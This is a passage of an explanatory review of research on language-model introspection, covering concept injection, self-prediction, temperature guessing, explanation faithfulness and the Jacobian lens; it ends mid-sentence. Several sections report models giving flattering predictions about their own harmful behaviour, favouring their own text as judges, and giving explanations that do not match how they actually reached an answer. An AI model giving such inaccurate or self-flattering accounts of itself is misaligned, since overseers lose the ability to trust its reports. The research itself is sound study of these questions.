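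Whether a model avoids false claims also depends on the prompt. False claims rose and correct detections fell when Macar and colleagues described an injected thought as "on the tip of your tongue", or asked whether the model noticed anything unusual without mentioning the experiment. Gemma began to confabulate when they presented the exchange as a story.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model can also deny an injection that its middle layers have registered. Kulveit and colleagues injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening exchange of a conversation. They had written that exchange themselves, so the model couldn't infer the injection from anything odd in its earlier replies. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from activations stored from the earlier text.

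The model almost always answered "no". The probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the vector at a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. A difference between the two conditions appeared around layer 48 of 64. Near layer 60 the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

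The signal reached the answer more often when the prompt included a document explaining how stored activations could carry such information, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 per cent, while without one it rose only to 0.8 per cent. To compare prompts, the researchers averaged the rates of correct answers with and without an injection:

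$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{injection}) + P(\text{no}\mid\text{no injection})}{2} = \frac{0.399 + 0.992}{2} \approx 0.70$$

Guessing would give 0.5, and the model scored 0.501 without the document.

The wording of the prompt clearly matters a great deal, but correct information about how introspection might work doesn't seem to be the reason accuracy improves. With the document on introspection, the model reached 84 per cent accuracy when the prompt wrongly stated that researchers had retrained its weights, which is higher than with the correct description. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient also reached 84 per cent when the researchers combined it with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

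Other large models show a similar gap between their middle layers and their answers. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B denied an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher in these trials than in trials without an injection. On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", an injection lowered that ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

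Post-training may partly explain the denials, because it often teaches models to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, and at a fairly low injection strength, detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent. Trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent, and false claims rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A test that relies on a model's ordinary answers could therefore miss much of what the model can detect. Post-training might also hide signals about a poem, though nobody has shown that in these experiments.

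### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models they tested detect that something has happened but not what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B at a range of layers and strengths. Neither model falsely claimed to detect an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model that made false claims in 10 per cent of trials would still have about a 4 per cent chance of making none in 30.

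| | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, worst to best layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Detected and correctly named, worst to best layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, with "dog" a distant second. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the concept, its mistakes should be related to it, so injecting "justice" might lead to "law". "Apple" may be Qwen's default word, since the model gives it a probability of 97 per cent when simply asked to name a word. Llama hardly ever gives that answer to the same request, yet "apple" was its most frequent wrong guess too.

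On this account, the correct names come only from the injection's push towards the word. Three further experiments support this:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the name of the injected concept. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points but detection by only up to 11.4 points.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, correct naming fell dramatically, which suggests that the model needed the continuing push to find the word.
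- Wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than correct ones, as if the injection needed time to overcome the default.

Lederman and Mahowald compare a model that detects only that something is odd with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then invent what it was. Such a model would meet a broad definition of introspection, but it could not explain why it chose a word, because the explanation would have to come from something other than what it detected.

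*Latent Introspection* provides some evidence on the other side. Kulveit and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured, in bits, how much the answers revealed about the injected concept. Identifying the right concept every time would yield $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, if all nine were equally likely. The layers near the end carried 1.05 bits when the prompt included the document on introspection, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine candidates down to between four and five. With the best prompt, the figure was 1.66 bits, and the model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread".

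Random noise could not produce this pattern. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish recognising a concept from merely becoming more likely to say its name. The researchers had removed the injection before asking, but the stored activations still contained its effects. Attention could carry those effects forward and make "programming" a more likely answer without any recognition.

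Results also vary between attempts on the same model. The LessWrong post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no case in which Llama-3.1-405B met Lindsey's criteria. When the injection was strong enough for the model to name the concept reliably, the rest of its text was nonsense. The layers tested included 70, 90 and 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald found the highest detection rate at layer 30 and the lowest at layer 70. They also counted only intelligible replies, even in settings where as few as 5 per cent were intelligible. These differences could explain much of the disagreement.

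### A prompt that has the same effect as an injection

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The test must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using the input alone. The model must also use a representation of one of its own states, which they call second-order computation. This is similar to reflection in programming. Every program uses values in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

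Concept injection meets the access condition by design, but it does not show second-order computation. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network became unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and dependent on the state, but the rule would not be monitoring the state in any interesting sense. Lindsey's requirement of a metacognitive representation is meant to exclude cases like this.

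In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which only the prompt was unusual. In what they call the "gaslight" condition, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they did not alter its activations.

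At first, the models could choose only between an injection and no injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false claims in normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. But they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. This alone is weak evidence that they can't detect their own states, because they had no way to say that the prompt was responsible.

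The researchers therefore added that option. Llama-3.1-70B then performed near chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity can explain the original detections. They do not conclude that these models are unable to introspect.

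Singh and colleagues accept that a system might monitor its own states without tracking their source. A person can likewise know that they crave bread without knowing whether the craving comes from hunger or from a smell in the street. But Singh and colleagues' result does show that when one of these models reports an injection, it isn't reliably reporting an injection in particular.

Some evidence also suggests that not every oddity in the text prompts a report. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" with a stray word such as "Bread" and injected nothing, neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama-3.1-405B claimed to detect a thought. A single misplaced word probably changes a model's activations much less than an instruction to be obsessed does, so the two results may be compatible. It would help to know how large each change is.

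### Predicting and controlling numbers taken from activations

Some researchers measure a model's activations instead of altering them, and test whether the model can predict the measurement. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label computed from the model's own activations. After enough examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

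Singh and colleagues tested whether a model needed its activations to predict the labels. Some labels came from a probe trained to detect whether an action was wrong, so a model could do well by judging the action. When the researchers trained the probe on randomly shuffled judgements, its labels no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For labels from another method, a simple classifier given the same number of examples did as well as the model or better, using only the vectors that enter the network before any layer processes them.

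The shuffled test is rather harsh, because the model must report an arbitrary pattern in its activations. A poet can often say that a line sounds sad to her, but she couldn't report the combined activity of a random set of neurons. The classifier is a stronger objection, since it shows the original success didn't require privileged access.

Singh and colleagues found much the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A prompt might contradict a fact the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly the model's layers favoured "Paris" and "Rome", divided each measurement into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. The classifiers received only two names, without the surrounding text.

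| Accuracy at predicting the level | Llama-3-70B, known fact | Llama-3-70B, false claim | Gemma-3-27B, known fact | Gemma-3-27B, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are. They seem to have learned from far more examples than the 30 in the model's prompt, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model used the same shortcut. But if a classifier can pass the experiment without seeing the conflict, passing it is poor evidence that a model has inspected its response to the conflict.

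Tests of control have the same problem. Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could change their activations on request, but the models did so while writing new sentences. A model asked to raise a "morally good" measurement can do so by writing about kindness. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *In-Context Neurofeedback* by making the model write the same sentence every time.

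Aoki and colleagues copied a technique from neuroscience in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a particular pattern in their brain activity. They told a model to maximise a score while repeating a fixed sentence. After each repetition, a probe used the model's activations to estimate the probability that the sentence had a certain property, such as a positive tone. An estimate of 0.62 gave a score of 62. In a second version the researchers reversed the scale, so the same estimate gave 38, and in a third the score was random. Each session had 50 rounds.

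A model that could control the measured state should have moved it up when high values earned points and down when low values did. The researchers tested two Llama-3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on about 250 sentences from each of three collections. In the middle layers, the estimated positivity of the neutral sentences rose over the session in all three versions, including the one with random scores. Some differences between versions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and collections.

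The task may be too hard to be a fair test of control. The probes were right only 73.1 per cent of the time on average, so the score was a noisy measure of what the model represented. The activations for a fixed sentence also change only when the preceding text changes, so almost nothing except the growing list of scores could change them. Lindsey's models did much better when he told them to think about aquariums while copying a sentence. But his instruction named the target, so an outsider who read the prompt could have predicted what the activations would contain. For now, there is evidence that models can represent a named concept when told to, but little evidence that they can find and adjust a state nobody has described to them.

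### A result that would tell the two apart

Shiller reran these experiments in December 2026 and also examined how much models' accuracy depends on their habit of denying that they have mental states. He concludes that rival explanations "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection", though he thinks a definite answer is not yet possible.

His verdict depends partly on where he places the burden of proof. He argues that we shouldn't assume current training produces introspection, so evidence that also fits a simpler explanation is only weak support for it. Someone who expected training to produce self-monitoring might find the same results more encouraging. He also argues that companies with stronger models should now have to show that those models are different. Anthropic could begin by running the three-option test on its own models.

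Some earlier experiments suggest that models detect more than a disturbance. When Lindsey injected "bread" before the planted word, Claude became less likely to call the word an accident. When G. and Lindsey swapped the stored request for one about haggis, Llama stopped noticing that they had written the start of its answer. A mechanism that responded to any interference should have made both models more likely to report a problem. The models seem instead to have compared the text with a stored state, although this might be an ordinary check on whether a word fits its context.

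A more decisive test would keep the amount of disturbance the same and vary only the content of the state. Gemma-3-27B would be a good subject, because its rhymes depend partly on activations at the line break. Researchers could replace those activations with ones from another couplet, which would have the same rhyme in half the trials and a different rhyme in the other half. Before the model wrote its next line, they would ask whether it was still going to rhyme with the word on the page. Its answers should differ between the two halves if it had access to the rhyme, but be much the same if it detected only interference.

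Even then, the model might answer by starting to compose the line and checking which rhyme came up. To meet the condition about second-order computation, researchers would also need to find a part of the network that, when disabled, leaves the model's rhyming unchanged but stops it from reporting the rhyme. The gates in Gemma are the closest example so far, because resetting them removed most of the model's reports of an injection but left most of its ability to name the concept.

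## Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could infer

If a chatbot says that it prefers short words, and its poems mostly contain short words, the statement is true, but anyone who had read the poems could have made it. To find out whether a model has privileged access to itself, researchers can compare its account of itself with an outsider's account based on the same public evidence. The outsider is usually another language model. If the outsider's account is just as accurate, the model's own account is no better than a well-informed guess. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same test to people in their job applicant study.

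The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the privileged access hypothesis as the idea that a model, under the right questioning, can draw on internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without some limit on the third party's computation, almost nothing would qualify, since a researcher with a copy of the network could in principle compute anything the network computes.

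A model can easily know more about itself than an outside model that has never seen its work, but this is much harder when the outside model has studied thousands of examples or is almost a copy of the first.

### Predicting an answer before giving it

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For example, the researchers showed a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model could not write out any reasoning before predicting. The researchers checked its prediction by having it continue the same words in a separate conversation.

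Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on sets of questions that neither had seen in training.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
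|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being more capable. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about how GPT-4o would behave. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If it had merely memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have stayed closer to the old behaviour.

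Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Before writing anything, a model would begin to compute its answer and then read off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the ability disappears for longer pieces of writing, since a simulation of a whole story probably doesn't fit into the computation behind a single word. When the models had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be positive, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

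Self-simulation would also be of limited use for explaining a poem, because a model could use it to predict that its next line will end in "night" but not to find out why. The advantage disappeared on a question closer to the causes of behaviour. In predicting whether Llama would be swayed by hints or by follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and a GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour 76.5 per cent.

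### Judging grammar

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data, design and much else, so a model might predict itself best simply because other models are less similar to it. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including outside models nearly identical to the one being predicted.

They used pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other, almost the same, is not. They measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

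$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

One measure is the log of the ratio between the probabilities a model gives two sentences. If the model gives the first sentence four times the probability of the second, this is log 4, or about 1.39. The other measure comes from asking the model a question, such as which sentence is better English, and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model uses its own sentence probabilities to answer, its answers should track them more closely than they track another model's, however similar that model is.

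The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model whose training differed only in its random starting point. They focused on 294 pairs on which at least some of the models disagreed. Nearly all the models did well on both measures, but the two were only weakly correlated (0.25 at most). A model's answers tracked a near-copy's probabilities about as well as its own. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models were, a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than another model's.

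One objection is that "Which is the better sentence?" isn't a question about probability, so a model might have access to its probabilities and rightly ignore them. A second experiment, which partly meets this objection, had the same result. It asked which of two words better continues a text. Some of the texts were random strings of words, so the models had no correct answer to agree on.

These findings weaken Binder and colleagues' conclusion but don't refute it, because Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models that hadn't been trained to predict themselves, and Binder's models needed that training. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But he doesn't think it shows that models are aware of how they process anything. Similarly, a poet may be good at guessing how she would finish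 a line because she would use the same vocabulary and habits to guess as to write it.

### Guessing the temperature

The dispute about temperature is partly about what introspection means. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the random draw favours likely words. Comșa and Shanahan chose it because people have no equivalent, so a model can't describe it by copying people's accounts of their own minds. Its value is also specific to a particular conversation, so a model can't have learned it in training.

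When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none. It did better when asked to write a short sentence about elephants first and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and correctly answered "low". At a high temperature it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", called its imagery unconventional, and correctly answered "high".

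Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as minimal introspection because a causal chain connects the temperature setting to the model's report. The temperature affected the sentence, the sentence affected the model's reasoning about it, and that reasoning led to the answer. All of this happened in text anyone could read, but they point out that it could equally happen in a hidden monologue.

Song and colleagues reply with an analogy. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly say whether she has a fever, and a causal chain connects her body to her answer. But she is reading an instrument that anyone else could read, which isn't what people normally mean by introspection.

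They also tested four models on the task, two from OpenAI and two from Google. Each model had to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and was told to make it "factual", told to make it "crazy" or given no such instruction. The researchers ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures. All four models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature was. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

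In a second study, each model judged sentences by all four models after being given a description of the original prompt. Accuracy was no better than chance, both in this task and when models judged a sentence they had just written. The model that wrote a sentence judged it no more accurately than a different model that read it.

The success of outsiders would do little to weaken Comșa and Shanahan's argument, since their definition allows a model to learn about itself by reading its own text. The low accuracy is a bigger problem, because their definition requires reports to be accurate. But they offered the elephant sentences as examples of what would count, and said that the model's judgement is not always accurate. The second team also could not test Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was no longer available.

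A model could in principle have a private way of detecting its temperature. At a high temperature, the software draws unlikely words more often, and the model's activations contain much of the information about which words were likely. If the model detected many unlikely words in its own sentence, it would have good evidence that its temperature was high, even if the sentence was meant to be crazy. The results suggest that these models make little use of this evidence.

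### Preferences trained into a model

The experiments described so far test whether a model knows what it would write or what the software's settings are. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model knows what its choices depend on, which is closer to asking a poet for her reasons.

They invented preferences at random and trained them into GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The models had to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character cared about five features, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

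$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is how much of feature $i$ the option has, on a common scale. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and size a weight of −50, he will prefer a small flat with high ceilings to a large one with low ceilings, other things being equal. The models were given 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

After training, the researchers used new choices to estimate the weights the models were using. They also asked the models to report their weights in fresh conversations that contained none of their earlier choices. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

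| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the trained-in preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with the trained-in preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers had the models practice on correct reports about half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. This practice also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest figure Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

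This is good evidence that a model can describe fairly accurately something it has learned only from examples. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because the original model had never seen the random choices and so was an easy outsider to beat. A fairer outsider would see the same 50 choices per character, and could probably work out the weights much as the researchers did. Such a comparison is even more important for the new characters, since another model might easily guess which cereal Jean Valjean would like.

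Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose flats with high ceilings may also train it to report that it values high ceilings, and that report may not depend on the process that makes the choice. To rule this out, researchers could change the weights inside the model without further training and see whether its reports change.

### Describing general habits

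Models are much worse at describing habits that nobody has recently trained into them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models (counting three leading models twice, with and without reasoning) to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. In one test, a model predicted how often it would give up a correct answer in each of many exam subjects when a user objected. The table shows average correlations between the models' predictions and their behaviour.

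| Source of the prediction | Given only a description | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as its answers about itself. Other models' descriptions of *themselves* predicted its behaviour better than its own description did. Given the same record of a model's past behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions than the model itself. The leading models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying which habits were their own.

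Asking models about themselves did change the answers in one way, by making them more flattering. Models predicted a rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that Binder's models did better because a model can begin to compute its answer to a single prompt, but never computes how often it does something across hundreds of conversations. If this is right, asking a chatbot "Why did you write 'night' here?" is more promising than asking "Do you overuse adjectives?", and reading a hundred of its poems would be a better way to learn about its habits as a poet.

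### Whether explanations help to predict behaviour

A good explanation should let people predict what would happen if circumstances were slightly different. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, it should be less likely to diagnose it in a younger patient who is otherwise similar. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from data on health, income, employment and banking, with some moral dilemmas.

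Five other models acted as predictors. They saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30 per cent. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The gain ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent.

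That alone doesn't show self-knowledge, since any sensible explanation might help. So the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
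| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Models' own explanations were more useful in every family, even when the outsider was the stronger model, but the outsiders' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Some of the models' advantage may come from reasoning they wrote before answering, although the Gemma models wrote none and still had a small advantage. All the outsiders came from other families, so the experiment doesn't show whether a near-copy of the model could have explained its answers equally well.

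The average also includes some very bad explanations. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

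Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd model behaviour from ordinary use, including some creative writing. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. An AI investigator edited the prompt and traced the change to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator replaced it with "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. The model could hardly give a more useful explanation of its story than the one the investigator found by editing the prompt.

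Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour. Training improved the predictions, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The researchers conclude that they have no evidence of privileged access.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds the opposite for internal processing. After training, models explained their own computations better than other models could, including more capable ones. But the other models also did better the more similar they were to the model they were explaining, so similarity may account for part of this advantage as well.

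A model's explanations of itself can improve without it gaining better access to its own workings. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter model which single word had most influenced its judgement of a text's mood. Blanking out the word it named changed the judgement in 12 per cent of cases before training and 30 per cent after. They had made the training examples by blanking out words one at a time and measuring the effect, which any outsider able to run the model could also have done.

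### Choosing among its own drafts

An artist also needs to know which of her attempts is best. A model can write ten openings for a story and choose one, and readers can judge whether it chose well. A good choice might show only good taste, so a test for self-knowledge would need a second model to choose from the same ten openings. If readers liked both choices equally, having written the openings gave the first model no advantage.

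The timing of the choice probably matters. A model choosing among finished drafts can read them, as an editor would. If it has to choose among undeveloped ideas, it needs to predict what it would do with each one, and Binder's models couldn't predict even the name of their own main character.

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) has part of the design that such a test would need. It compares human raters with three AI judges on ideas for marketing campaigns. An AI judge sees a brand, a brief and two responses, and picks the better one or declares a tie. One version of the instructions tells it to prefer unusual insights to conventional ones. From many such choices, researchers can calculate a strength $\theta$ for each model, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$:

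$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model that leads by 0.5 in strength wins about 62 per cent of the time. A judge that favoured its own work would give itself a higher strength than the human raters and the other AI judges gave it. Disagreement with the human raters alone would not be enough to show favouritism, since AI judges might share a taste that people don't.

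*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, reports that models favour their own text when evaluating writing. Whether they can recognise it is disputed. Blandfort and Pawar cite two studies in which models picked out their own text more often than chance, and a later one in which ten models rarely did so. Separate programs trained for the purpose can accurately identify which model wrote a text, so an outsider seems to do better at this task than the model itself.

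A model might favour its own work without recognising it. G. and Lindsey found that models predict their own answers more confidently than other models' answers. If a model judging drafts prefers text that seems natural to it, its own drafts will have an unfair advantage. This could be especially harmful in creative work, because the most natural draft is likely to be the least surprising. The flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar measured could also inflate a model's ratings, at least when it knows the draft is its own. It would therefore be sensible to ask for the rating in a new conversation, without saying who wrote the draft.

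### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Factual questions make it easier to check whether a model knows its limits, because a model can either answer or say that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

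If one model has a rate of 50 per cent and another a rate of 5 per cent, it is tempting to conclude that the second knows much more about the limits of its knowledge. But the rate also depends on how willing a model is to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and declining earns nothing. A model that expects to be right with probability $p$ should answer only if

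$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining scores zero, it should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Two models that are both 60 per cent sure of an answer, and equally good at judging this, would behave differently if training had penalised mistakes more heavily in one than in the other. A model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero without knowing anything about itself.

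A better test of self-knowledge would ask each model how confident it is and check whether it is more confident when it is right. Even then, a model might only be recognising that a question is hard for everyone. Blandfort and Pawar found that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in a model's performance across exam subjects was specific to that model. The outsider used for comparison should therefore be another model that predicts which questions the first one will get right. Binder and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, as mixed but generally positive evidence that models have an advantage in judging their own knowledge.

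A chatbot's willingness to guess also affects how it explains its poems. If it always gives a reason for choosing a word, it may have no information about why it chose the word, or it may have a weak signal and a habit of answering anyway. Researchers could test which is true by telling it that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and that an invented reason is worse than none. If it then declined mostly when its reasons would have been false, it would have some information about the limits of its self-knowledge. The instructions would have changed only its willingness to guess if it declined just as often when its reasons would have been true.

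## Which parts of its processing a model can put into words

Addition is a good test of self-explanation because researchers can trace how a model reached its answer and then ask the model to explain it. Lindsey and colleagues did both with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which also found that the model plans rhymes. To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Neither route is enough alone, but any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a good estimate and the last digit together give 95.

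When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives 95, but the model didn't use it.

A model can add correctly but explain its method incorrectly because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training rewarded whatever method predicted the correct digits. The model learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of how they add, and nothing in training required its explanation to match the method it used. A model could likewise learn to write a good line of verse by one method and describe a different one when explaining it.

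A model may still be able to report some parts of a calculation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and found internal representations of 21, 42 and 49, which became prominent in that order at successively later layers. When they edited these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, and replacing 42 with 63 made it more likely to answer 70. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition in some other form.

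The researchers think representations like those of 21 and 42 are the ones a model can readily put into words. If so, a model could truthfully say that it got 21 as an intermediate result, but not how it added 4 and 17. That would resemble Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can report intermediate results but not the process that produced them. In this experiment, the researchers didn't ask the model to explain the sum.

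### The Jacobian lens

To find the representations that a model is ready to put into words, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would, on average, change what the model says at that point or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

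- $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$.
- $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector at the end of the network at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one.
- The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

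To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into word probabilities as if it were the final vector:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that

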